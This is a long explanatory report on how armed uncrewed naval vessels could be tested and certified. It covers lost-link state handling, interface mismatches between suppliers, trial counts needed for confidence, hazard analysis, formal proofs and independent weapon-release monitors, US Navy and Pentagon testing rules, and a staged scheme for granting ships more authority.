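War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, by the retired submarine officer Thomas Shugart, proposes that the United States and China agree how to tell each other when an uncrewed vessel is no longer under control. Ukraine gave Romania a warning like this before its boat reached Constanta. Those governments are friendly. Rivals have more reason to keep quiet, because a navy that announces a lost ship also reveals that its communications have failed and roughly where the ship is.

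In the example, the warning has to go from the destroyer to its headquarters, then to the other government, and down to the frigate within half an hour. If the destroyer is within radio range, its captain should call the frigate directly. Otherwise the two navies need a line that someone answers at any hour, but China has tended to treat military contact as a reward for good behaviour by the United States. In November 2025, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems, which might help if both sides keep using them during a crisis.

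### Extending existing agreements

The United States and China have a 2014 memorandum on safe behaviour between their warships and aircraft. Both countries also follow the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which navies around the Pacific adopted that year. Shugart finds that the definitions in both appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum bars commanders from shining lasers at people on another ship, but does not cover blinding an uncrewed ship's cameras or jamming its control link. The memorandum also forbids boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent. Extending that rule to uncrewed ships would address seizures like the one in 2016.

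He suggests that the United States, preferably together with its allies, first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed vessels. Small amendments agreed with China would follow, then a fuller agreement that could ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vessels and define areas where they must sail unarmed. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes an exercise that tested such rules in an imagined South China Sea crisis. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt them even if China did not, and Shugart said the country would give up little by doing so because it would probably program its vessels that way anyway.

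The exercise also suggested that the rules might not work in a full crisis, when both sides might deliberately put uncrewed vessels at risk to apply pressure without killing anyone. Past agreements have had a similar limit, since they can prevent accidents but not a confrontation that one side wants. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, made collisions between their navies fewer and less severe, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

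The wider rules have been slow to develop. In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for COLREGS, expected voluntary guidance for autonomous ships to take effect in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. By 2025 it had moved those dates to 2026 and 2032. These rules are for merchant ships, so navies will still have to agree separately on how an uncrewed warship should behave. The US Navy's first new medium uncrewed vessels are due more than four years before the mandatory rules take effect.

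## How could tests show that the components work together?

Two products can pass all their makers' tests and still fail when connected, because each maker tests against its own assumptions about the other product. Suppose the destroyer's C2 software declares a link lost after 30 seconds, and the USV's autonomy software does so after five minutes. Both timers work as designed, but for four and a half minutes the officer's screen shows the USV heading for a rendezvous while it is still on patrol.

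Mismatched units can cause the same trouble. If the C2 software sends a speed limit of 10 in knots and the autonomy software reads it as metres per second, the ship may travel at 19 knots. A mismatch over which component checks authority is harder to spot. The maker of the weapon-control software may expect the autonomy software to check that an order came from the station in command, while the maker of the autonomy software expects the weapon-control software to do it. Each product then meets its own specification even though neither checks where the order came from.

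The two makers may also interpret a missing reply differently. Suppose the C2 maker expected ships to reply only when they reject an order, so its software shows an order as accepted if no reply arrives. The USV's software replies to every order, so a missing reply means that the order or the reply was lost. If a jammer blocks an order, the officer's screen will then show it as accepted. The boats that rejected their inputs off California in May 2025 may have had some mismatch, but the public accounts don't give enough detail to tell.

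### Writing requirements that a team can test

A test team has to know what counts as a pass before the test begins. A policy that calls for "appropriate" human judgement gives the team nothing to measure. Stumborg and colleagues, at the Center for Naval Analyses, developed a method for turning such policies into engineering requirements. They collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, ranging from targeting doctrine to papers by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates, concerns unrelated to autonomy, and concerns that nobody could measure or act on. They wrote the remaining 565 as questions and sorted them into their 13 areas of risk.

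A programme office can turn a question into a contract requirement by changing "Can the system" to "The system shall". One question is whether a system that has lost command and control can be prohibited from engaging individual targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. As a requirement, this would be almost the same as the lost-communications rule that the Pentagon dropped from its directive in 2023. A programme manager could therefore restore the rule for one ship by putting it in the contract.

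The office discards questions that do not apply to its ship and divides the rest into two groups. The ship must meet the "threshold" requirements. If it cannot, the office has to find more money, relax the requirement or stop the programme. "Objective" requirements are desirable, and any that the ship does not meet become risks for the commander who uses it. Stumborg and colleagues prefer contract requirements to policy statements because a supplier that misses a requirement generally does not get paid.

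Some of the 565 questions are still very hard to test. One is whether the system can distinguish between benign and hostile intentions, and changing "can" to "shall" does not define what counts as a pass. Before engineers can write a test for even a clear requirement, such as "The ship shall hold fire after losing contact," they have to decide how many seconds the ship has to react and whether a link that works in only one direction counts as lost.

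### From the interface to the fleet

The cheapest test checks whether a component conforms to its interface. A test program sends the component every message in the interface control document, along with some faulty ones, and compares its responses with the document. The test can find a missing field or a value outside the permitted range. It will find the mistake over knots only if the document states the unit and the test measures the resulting speed. It cannot find assumptions that neither maker wrote down, such as an assumption about which product checks authority.

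In a simulation, the products run together against a computer model of the ship, the sea and the radio links. A team can run thousands of cases overnight, including collisions and missile launches that it could never stage at sea. But a simulated link fails only in the ways its programmers thought of, and simulated sea conditions may be easier to handle than real ones.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, used physical trials to make a simulation more realistic. They sent a model ship across a laboratory pool about 100 times and measured how far its motion differed from their equations' predictions. They then added disturbances of that size to the simulation. They used 1,500 simulated runs to build predictions of the ship's movement and another 1,500 to check them. In 60 later trials with waves, the disturbances went outside the expected range twice. Because this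 happened even in a pool with artificial waves, a simulation of the open Pacific needs to be based on many more measurements.

A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces the simulated computers with the real ones. *Solgenia* (2025) describes such a rig for a test vessel intended to help develop autonomous water taxis. The rig simulates the vessel's motion, the current and the delay in communications. The control computer uses the same interface for the rig as for the real vessel, so engineers can switch between them without rewriting the connection. Tests on a rig like this can show that a computer takes 40 seconds to restart when the design allows ten, but they cannot detect physical damage to the vessel's equipment, such as an antenna corroded by spray.

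Trials at sea add real antennas, weather and people. The team can cut the link by switching off the control station's transmitter, but most failures are less clear-cut, so it should also test weak, intermittent and one-way links, all of which jamming can produce. The team needs a separate safety radio to stop the ship in an emergency. The ship's software must not count that radio as a working link, or it will never detect the loss of contact being tested.

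Sea trials are usually small. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a study in which five people took control of a real autonomous vessel in a sheltered harbour basin. They imagined they were in charge of ten ferries from the shore, one of which had developed a problem. A test with five people can reveal a confusing screen, but it can't show how often a tired watch team would take control of the wrong ship.

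Trials that mix vessels from several makers come last. Ten vessels form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 30 form 435. Paine and colleagues, whose boats divided up patrol tasks among themselves, noted that earlier studies had used six or fewer marine robots. They used ten boats of one make and six of another, but as two separate fleets, so their results provide little evidence of how a mixed fleet would behave. A mixed trial is also the hardest to investigate afterwards. If one of 30 boats stops, engineers have to line up records from several companies, which works only if all the clocks agree.

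### One lost-link test in full

Suppose the patrolling USV has a launcher with an inert missile. The test team attaches a recorder to the wires that carry the firing signal. The recorder has to be separate from the ship's software, because a fault that sends a false firing signal might also keep the signal out of the ship's log.

The ship should receive one heartbeat per second. As in the earlier design, it enters the degraded state after five missed heartbeats and the lost state after 60 seconds. An officer has selected boat A as a target, and the engagement order stays valid throughout the test. The missile needs a separate release command.

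| Time after the cut | What the test team does | What the USV should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes before | Sends the engagement order for boat A, but no release command | Accept the order and report the missile ready |
| 0 | Blocks the radio and satellite links in both directions | Continue its patrol |
| 5 seconds | Nothing | Enter the degraded state and stop sending video |
| 60 seconds | Nothing | Enter the lost state, power down the missile and start its lost-link behaviour |
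| 3 minutes | Sends boat B, which looks like boat A, towards the USV | Keep clear and hold fire |
| 10 minutes | Lets through one heartbeat and an expired release command for boat A, then blocks the links again | Enter the recovering state, discard the command, and return to the lost state within a minute |
| 12 minutes | Restores both links | Enter the recovering state, report what has happened and wait for the operator |
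| 14 minutes | Confirms the patrol order | Enter the connected state |
| 16 minutes | Sends a new release command for boat A | Prepare the missile and send the firing signal |

The weapon-safety condition is that no firing signal reaches the launcher before the final release command. The last step of the test, which sends that command, matters because a launcher with a broken wire would pass all the earlier steps.

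To pass, the USV must meet the weapon-safety condition and then fire when it should. Each change of state must occur within two seconds of the expected time, and the ship's log must list the expired command as discarded. The destroyer's screen must show the link as lost while the links are blocked, since the C2 software is part of the test. If a firing signal comes early, the team should stop all trials until it finds the cause. If a change of state comes three seconds late, engineers can correct the timer and repeat the test.

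A single run would not reveal a fault like the one that apparently sent the Fire Scout helicopter the wrong way in 2010, when a command arrived just as the lost-link routine was starting. The team should therefore repeat the test, sending the expired command a tenth of a second later each time, from 59 to 61 seconds after the cut. That takes 21 runs, or about nine hours on a hardware-in-the-loop rig if each run lasts 26 minutes.

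Another version of the test should begin with an order telling the USV to expect no heartbeats for half an hour. The same cut should then cause no change of state until the half hour is over. This tests whether the software at both ends treats missing heartbeats the same way.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a ship mishandles a lost link 1% of the time. It has a 99% chance of passing any one trial, so its chance of passing 299 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. A less reliable ship would have a smaller chance. After 299 independent trials with no failures, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

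The number of trials grows about tenfold each time the target becomes ten times stricter:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at eight trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 days |
| 1% | 299 | about 5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | just over a year |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 10 years |

One failure makes the job longer. A team that plans to allow for one needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim.

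If 30 ships each lost their link once a day, the fleet would have about 11,000 lost links a year. At a failure rate of 1%, it could mishandle about 110 of them. Most of these failures might be harmless, such as a late turn for the rendezvous, but others might not be, so five weeks of perfect trials would not be enough to show that an armed fleet is safe.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one simulated case 299 times may produce the same result 299 times, so the team has to vary the weather, traffic, timing and type of link failure roughly as they would vary at sea. It cannot do this for an enemy's actions, because an enemy will look for conditions that the trials left out. The 1% limit therefore applies to faults and accidents, and is a much weaker guide to the risk under attack.

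### Nearly 60,000 combinations

A ship's components also change. Suppose the USV and its control station have ten components in total, such as the radios, the C2 software and the perception software, each in three versions. That makes 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, combinations. Running the 26-minute lost-link test once on each combination would take almost three years without a break.

Most of the mismatches described above involve only two components, so a team can aim to test every pair of versions at least once. Ten components with three versions each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, for a total of 405. Each test of a complete system covers 45 of these combinations, so at least nine tests are needed. In practice, some combinations are repeated across tests, and a well-chosen set has about 15 tests.

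Testing pairs of versions can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions are used together. One version of a radio might store undelivered messages, one version of the C2 software might send release commands without an expiry time, and one version of the weapon-control software might treat such commands as valid for ever. The ship could then fire on an order from the day before, although any two of these versions would be safe with a different version of the third component. There are 3,240 possible sets of three versions from different components, and 15 tests can include at most 1,800 of them.

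The tests can also miss a fault that appears only occasionally, because the team may test the pair that causes it just once. Testing pairs is a good way to find simple mismatches with little effort, but the team still has to run the 299 trials on the combination it plans to send to sea.

### Analysing the control structure

Trials cannot measure very rare events. To show that a ship would fire wrongly after fewer than one in a million lost links, a navy would need about three million trials without a failure. *IDDMBSE* (2026), a proposal for verifying autonomous systems, combines trials with mathematical proof and monitoring during use, because each has a different weakness. Proofs depend on simplified models, trials cannot guarantee that no faults remain, and monitoring alone does not improve the design.

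A team also has to decide which rare events to look for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding them before an accident happens. It starts from the commands that people and software give, whereas older methods mostly start from a broken part and trace its effects. STPA takes this approach because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes, a system can cause an accident while every component works properly.

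*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method's four steps. The team first defines the losses it wants to prevent, such as the sinking of a trawler, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who can command what and which reports come back. Next it looks for unsafe control actions, and finally it works out how each might happen.

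A command, such as permission to fire, can be unsafe in four ways. The launcher may not receive permission when the destroyer is under attack, or may receive it when the target is a trawler. Permission may also arrive at the wrong time, such as after a ceasefire, or last too long because a jammer has blocked the officer's cancellation. The last case suggests a new requirement that permission end unless the officer renews it, and a new test in which the team blocks only the cancellation.

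*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025) applied the method to a merchant ship with some of its systems impaired. Through expert workshops, the researchers found 31 unsafe control actions and 92 ways they could lead to a loss. Seventeen of the 92 involved connections between the ship and its remote centre or among systems aboard. In one machinery example, the ship does not start its backup propulsion when the main engine fails, and drifts into busy waters. The researchers acknowledge that STPA is poor at finding "unknown unknowns", because analysts start from hazards and a control structure they have already defined.

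STPA is a sensible choice for remotely supervised ships. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. STPA's main drawback is that it lists dangers without showing how likely each one is.

Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026), in *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, combined STPA with fault trees, diagrams of which failures together would be enough to cause an accident. They studied a hypothetical cargo ship in heavy North Sea traffic and found five main ways a collision could happen. In one, a slow link prevents the remote centre from intervening in time. In another, the ship and the centre conflict over who is in control during a handover.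 The slow-link case is a reason to repeat the lost-link test with a link that is slow but still working.

Voutzoulidis and Tigkas could not calculate how likely each route was because there was no reliable failure data for several of the ship's functions. They checked the analysis for consistency but did not test it in a simulation or on a ship. Neither cargo-ship study covered weapons. Cruz and colleagues covered weapons but studied software that advises a crew, so a team working on an armed USV would have to extend the analysis to an uncrewed ship.

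### Proving a small part

Engineers can sometimes prove that software will never do a particular thing. They describe the software as a mathematical model, state the property they want, and use a computer to check that the property holds in every case. This is practical for the few rules that control a missile's release, but not for a whole warship.

On an underwater vehicle operated by Britain's National Oceanography Centre, a component called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot to enforce safety, according to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). It must guard against collisions with underwater structures, whether a person or the software causes the danger.

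*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reports a proof that the engine's model cannot deadlock, meaning it can never reach a state with no next step. The researchers used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The simpler kind of tool, which checks every state one by one, could not handle the engine because its model includes real numbers, such as distances, which can take infinitely many values.

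The result rules out freezing, a serious fault because a frozen safety component can't protect anyone. But it does not show that the engine blocks the right commands. It also applies only to the model, so a programmer could still make a mistake when turning the model into code.

The most useful property to prove for the armed USV would be the release rule described earlier, that the ship cannot fire without a valid release command. A proof would cover every arrival time between 59 and 61 seconds, while the test covers only 21 of them. But the proof would cover only what the engineers put in the model. If they left out the ship's clock, for example, it would not cover a false GPS time.

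Researchers have also applied this kind of mathematics to steering. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes experiments in which a controller with safety guarantees docked a scale-model ship. Docking in a calm pool is a much narrower task than avoiding traffic at sea, where other captains' behavior does not follow a mathematical model.

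### An independent monitor aboard

A ship can also carry a second, simpler system that monitors the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller does the normal work, a monitor checks for danger, and a simple, verified controller takes over if necessary. On the armed USV, the monitor could sit between the weapon-control software and the launcher and block any firing signal that broke the release rules, so the safe fallback would simply be not to fire.

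If the weapon-control software and its monitor fail independently, adding the monitor greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the software sends a wrong firing signal after 1 in 1,000 lost links, and the monitor fails to block 1 in 1,000 of those signals. Together they would fire wrongly after one lost link in a million. Showing this by testing them together would take about three million trials, but testing them separately would take about 3,000 trials each. The monitor's trials could be very quick, because engineers can feed it false signals on a workbench.

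As with backup links, a monitor protects much less if it shares a weakness with the software it checks. Suppose one in ten of the software's errors comes from a faulty clock that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses all of them. The ship would then fire wrongly after about 1 in 10,000 lost links, a hundred times as often as it would without the shared clock. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that separating the monitor in the design does not make it independent. Engineers also have to look for shared sensors, power, processors, communications and timing.

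Dietrich and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance monitor. It calculates the positions another vessel could reach in the next two and a half seconds, and orders a turn if any of them would create a collision risk under COLREGS. The researchers compared it with a monitor that predicts one future track and another that uses only the vessels' current movement.

| Monitor | Encounters | Encounters missed | Collisions |
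|---|---|---|---|
| Range of possible positions | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| One predicted track | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Current movement only | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The new monitor did best, but the difference between no collisions and one could easily be luck. By the calculation used for lost links, 40 encounters without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 7%. The tests also used model vessels, one metre and 2.6 metres long, in an area of about four metres by seven. Cameras around the pool gave their positions very accurately, whereas a USV would have to rely on its own sensors, perhaps with its radar off.

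A weapon monitor's task would be easier in some ways, because it could check definite conditions in the release rules, such as whether the order has expired. But if it relied on the same perception software, it could not prevent an attack on a trawler that the software had mislabelled. Giving the monitor its own camera and recognition software might help, but they would be much harder to verify than a clock and a list of orders.

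A monitor can also block a missile launch that the commander needs, so the monitor's makers will face pressure to add an override. If the override works by radio, it will fail when the link does. If the ship's main software can use the override, a fault in that software can bypass the monitor.

### Why every update reopens the question

The 299 trials are evidence only about the software that the ship was running at the time. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so the team can combine the old trials with new ones only after showing that the change could not have affected the results. This is difficult to show because a change in one product can expose an assumption in another. For example, if a new version of the C2 software sends heartbeats every two seconds, a ship that expects one every second would register a lost link far more often, even if the new version is otherwise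 better.

Updating one of the ten components to a fourth version adds 19,683 combinations to the original 59,049. Three tests are enough to pair the new version with every version of the other nine components, but they cover only a third of the 324 ways it can combine with versions of two other components.

The hazard analysis may also change. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas point out that adding a backup link or changing who has authority alters the combinations of failures that can cause a collision. A change that improves safety can therefore make part of the old analysis wrong.

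The navy may not be able to update everything together. A USV at sea might keep its old software for weeks after the destroyer has installed a new version, so the team has to test the old version of each product with the new version of the other. The team should test changes to settings just as carefully, because lengthening a timeout from one minute to five alters when the USV turns for home, even though the code stays the same.

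Engineers can rerun the simulations and hardware-in-the-loop tests overnight after each update, and save sea trials for larger changes. They can also keep the release rules and the monitor separate from software that changes often, so that they don't have to repeat the proof after an update elsewhere. This separation helps least with perception software. A new version may recognise missile boats better on average but mislabel trawlers that the old version identified correctly, and a proof about release commands would not reveal the error.

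## What testing is required today, and is it enough?

The only firm test that US law sets for medium and large uncrewed ships is a 720-hour run without maintenance, required by section 122. It does not cover the C2 software or the vessel autonomy software, so a ship could pass and still turn the wrong way the first time it lost contact.

Under the text that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the Navy must write the test into each contract. It cannot accept the vessels until its secretary certifies to Congress that the test succeeded, and until then it can pay contract financing of no more than 80% to a large company or 90% to a small one. These terms give builders a strong reason to take the test seriously, but the test is fairly lenient. The act requires the run "on any of the following", so on a literal reading, testing only the propulsion or only the electrical system might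 be enough. The run can also take place on land, with equipment that matches the ship's. An engine that broke down at random once every 720 hours on average would still have a 37% chance of passing.

Running the software for the same 720 hours would not prove much either. If the ship lost its link once a day, it would lose it 30 times, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

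The rule may not apply to ships the Navy leases. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports a $4.3 billion Navy plan under which companies would have up to 65 medium vessels available for lease by fiscal 2031. Section 122 covers construction contracts, "other agreements" and spending from procurement accounts, so its coverage of a leased ship could depend on how the Navy writes and funds the lease.

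### What the Pentagon requires of armed ships

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons goes much further, but it applies only when a ship carries a weapon. It requires rigorous checks of the weapon's hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. The weapon has to work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, which for an uncrewed ship should include jamming. Testers also have to look for emergent behaviour, which is behaviour nobody designed into the system. Semi-autonomous weapons can be exempt from the senior review, but they still have to go through these tests.

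Once the weapon is in service, engineers must still rerun tests after each change to show that the change has not weakened the safety features. They must also identify any new operating states. For example, if a company added a fifth state to the lost-link software described earlier, it would have to test that state and the transitions into and out of it. According to a March 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service, these requirements also apply to changes that come from machine learning.

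The directive does not say how many trials are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. What counts as the weapon is also open to dispute under the directive. If a company supplies the ship and a separate Navy programme supplies a container of missiles, that programme could test the container thoroughly and treat the ship mainly as transport. No one would then test for faults that arise between the ship and the container.

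The Pentagon is rewriting the directive, and Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortens testing and verification. CSIS describes the yearly reviews as the directive's first fixed review cycle. With reviews that frequent, a two-year test programme could start under one version and finish under another.

The Pentagon has had more detailed guidance since December 2024, in a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, plans to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals to help the services field weapons faster, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

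A newer instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as rigorously as code that people write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These reviews should catch some mistakes in C2 software, but a reviewer who reads one company's code will not see what another company assumed about that code.

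### The Marine Corps' armed boat

The best public example of an operational test of an armed uncrewed vessel is probably a Marine Corps trial in fiscal 2023. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* describes five prototype boats, much smaller than Seahawk, that could travel to a patrol area, wait there and launch loitering munitions (small drones that circle before diving onto a target). In the trial, the boats reached their patrol area, fired at simulated ships and manoeuvred safely when they met another vessel on the way.

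This was an "early operational assessment", which was not meant to establish whether the boats were effective or reliable. The testers collected no data on how well the boats would withstand hacking. A classified report from May 2024 contains further findings, and the public summary does not mention lost communication links.

The Marine Corps changed what it wanted from the boats in July 2023 and ended the rapid-prototyping programme that September, so the decision does not necessarily mean the boats had done badly. The Marines plan to restart the effort as a conventional programme in fiscal 2027 and intend a later version to concentrate on gathering sensor data.

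The secrecy may still leave Galliano and Saronic, two of the three companies building the Navy's medium vessels, to discover for themselves the problems that the testers found. The third, Huntington Ingalls, is building ten of the vessels and may already know about those problems because it supplied the autonomy systems for the boats that were tested.

### What testers and auditors have found

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 has chapters on two uncrewed Navy aircraft but none on an uncrewed surface ship, although Seahawk deployed only a year later. Seahawk may still have been tested, since DOT&E concentrates on a list of 173 systems and a prototype can easily fall outside it. But DOT&E can add a system because of its cost, importance in combat, or interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and a ship armed with missiles would seem to qualify.

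The results for the systems that DOT&E did examine are a reason for caution. It found four of 11 (36%) effective in fiscal 2025, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a decline. Ten of the year's 28 evaluations also lacked the data for a full judgement. Common problems included immature software and poor network connections, and an uncrewed ship depends on both its software and its network.

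DOT&E also wants the Pentagon to invest in simulated ranges where real onboard computers can run autonomy software, and in test areas where several uncrewed systems can operate together. Recent cuts to the test workforce may leave fewer people to use them, and DOT&E is planning to study the effects of those cuts.

GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (January 2026) looked at nine classes of crewed ships and submarines, but the weaknesses it found would affect uncrewed ships too. Commands that represent the sailors who will use a ship often have little part in planning its tests. GAO recommended including them consistently. The Navy disagreed, though it said its next test manual would suggest inviting them. Their absence could matter a great deal for an uncrewed ship, because a watch officer is more likely than an engineer to notice that "received" looks like "accepted" on the screen.

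The Navy's test centres also lack digital connections to each other. Staff have crossed the country to run part of a test in person, and sometimes found on arrival that the equipment wasn't ready. Programme managers pay for their own tools and have little reason to build ones that other programmes could use. Yet one simulation that the Navy funded for decades has at least halved the number of live tests needed. The Navy agreed to GAO's recommendation for a shared plan. An armed USV would badly need such a plan, because its C2 software, autonomy software and missiles may come from three programmes that test in different places.

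The Navy already operates a large ship by remote control, a destroyer nearly 50 years old that it uses to test missile defences. Operators have repeatedly lost part of their steering control because of errors between the ship's control console and its steering. The Navy says it has procedures for retaking control before any danger arises, and it plans to upgrade the system. GAO wants a decision on how to replace the ship's test capability, and the Navy partly agreed. An advantage of uncrewed ships is that the Navy could fire at one to test its defences without risking a crew.

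GAO's July assessment scored the medium-vessel programme on seven practices that successful companies use. As of January 2026, the Navy had put only one into effect, collecting feedback from users. It had not begun to test a complete digital prototype, or to test a physical one in operational conditions and feed the results into a digital model, and it had documented no plans to do either. These scores predate the marketplace's launch in March, so they may have improved since.

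The programme told GAO that it was not developing any software and would rely on commercial products. It planned to qualify companies partly by testing autonomy and performance. Its cybersecurity plans are not due for approval until January 2028, at least three months after the Navy expects the first vessels.

GAO's June report on autonomous systems covers organisation more than testing, but it helps explain these gaps. The Navy has funded ships, submarines and aircraft separately, which can hide how much they need the same technology, so nobody has a strong reason to pay for testing it properly. GAO recommended managing the projects together, and the Navy has since moved about 200 of them from 25 offices into one, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. That office could pay for joint tests that no single programme would fund.

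### Fast trials or proof first

Supporters of faster fielding think the Navy will learn more by putting vessels to sea than by planning tests for years. In spring 2026, the Navy asked companies for "technically mature" medium vessels, with proposals due on 17 April and tests on the water by the end of September. Shephard Media's *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes* reported that the Navy wanted the vessels operational in fiscal 2027. Companies have to produce a working vessel before the Navy commits development money, so a bad design costs the Navy relatively little.

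The Pentagon wants to apply similar thinking across the services through Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026 to adopt autonomous systems faster. Two of the officials involved, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they also promised new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They did not specify in the letter when operational testing would begin.

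GAO partly supports this side. Navy test officials told GAO that their traditional methods could show that a ship met specifications written years earlier without showing that it was useful to the fleet. Early trials with sailors help avoid that problem.

A competition mostly shows how a vessel performs that day. In 2025 the Navy praised a demonstration of boat-control software, and a month later more than a dozen boats stopped during a larger exercise. The long voyage in the 2026 trials took roughly 26 hours, while Congress requires an engine to run for almost 28 times as long. Buying from several companies also increases the number of software combinations that have to work together. If a ship's ability to tell a trawler from a missile boat isn't tested until combat, a mistake could kill the trawler's crew.

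The Navy has previously kept people aboard its prototypes during trials. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety personnel disabled the Overlord vessels 13 times in the Pacific, according to the officer who managed the programme, who was still optimistic about the vessels. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how long they sailed or why people stepped in each time. But each case gave engineers something to investigate, and a ship with nobody aboard would have had to cope without anyone stepping in.

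When a system enters service before operational testing, evidence of whether it works may not follow. In fiscal 2016 the Navy fielded two mine-hunting systems without initial operational testing. Nine years later, DOT&E still could not determine whether the equipment package they belong to was effective, because the Navy had supplied too little data from real use.

### Permission in stages

A compromise would be to send ships to sea early but give them more authority only as evidence accumulates. The Pentagon recently adopted a similar approach for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

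For an uncrewed ship, the stages might look like this:

| What the ship may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Patrol unarmed near a crewed ship | The 720-hour run, plus tests of the complete system on a hardware-in-the-loop rig |
| Patrol unarmed beyond direct radio range, with a dummy missile aboard | 299 deliberate lost links at sea, all handled correctly |
| Carry live missiles, but fire only after an officer's release command | About 3,000 lost links with no false firing signal, plus trials against a team that tries to jam and hack the ship |
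| Attack a fixed military target that an officer selected earlier, without a working link | Live firings with the link cut, assessed by people outside the programme |

The required number of trials is manageable because a fleet can run them while it works. If ten ships from one maker each cut their own links once a day, they would complete 299 trials in a month and another 3,000 in the next ten months, and they could scout for the fleet throughout. The Navy would have useful ships almost at once and armed ones about a year later, which is a reasonable delay for much better evidence.

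However, the scheme would slow software updates. Suppose the maker changes the software that handles lost links every three months. Ten ships would complete only about 900 trials on each version, enough to rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 300. To reach 3,000, the maker would have to show that trials of earlier versions still counted, or leave the lost-link and release software unchanged for most of a year. It could still update other parts that cannot affect that software. Companies that market rapid updates as an advantage may object.

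Commanders would also want to skip stages in a crisis. Under the counter-drone memo, they must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and the same reasoning would apply to a ship whose missiles might protect a destroyer. Setting a deadline after which permission expires unless the evidence has arrived would avoid a repeat of the mine-hunting case, in which the systems stayed in service without that evidence.

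The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule saves time when a product is stable, but it too would work poorly for ships, because the Navy would have to treat even a small update to a ship's C2 software as a material change until tests showed otherwise.

Someone other than the maker and the programme office should decide when a ship moves up a stage, because both want to deliver on time. DOT&E is the obvious candidate if it has enough staff. Congress could also enforce the early stages by adding a lost-link test to section 122, which already withholds money and blocks delivery until a test succeeds.

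The table does not include permission for a ship to choose targets among crewed vessels while out of contact. Testers can safely cut a ship's link thousands of times and record whether it sends a false firing signal. It is much harder to establish in peacetime whether the ship can recognise an enemy, because its patrols would encounter many ordinary ferries and trawlers but few warships trying to look like them.
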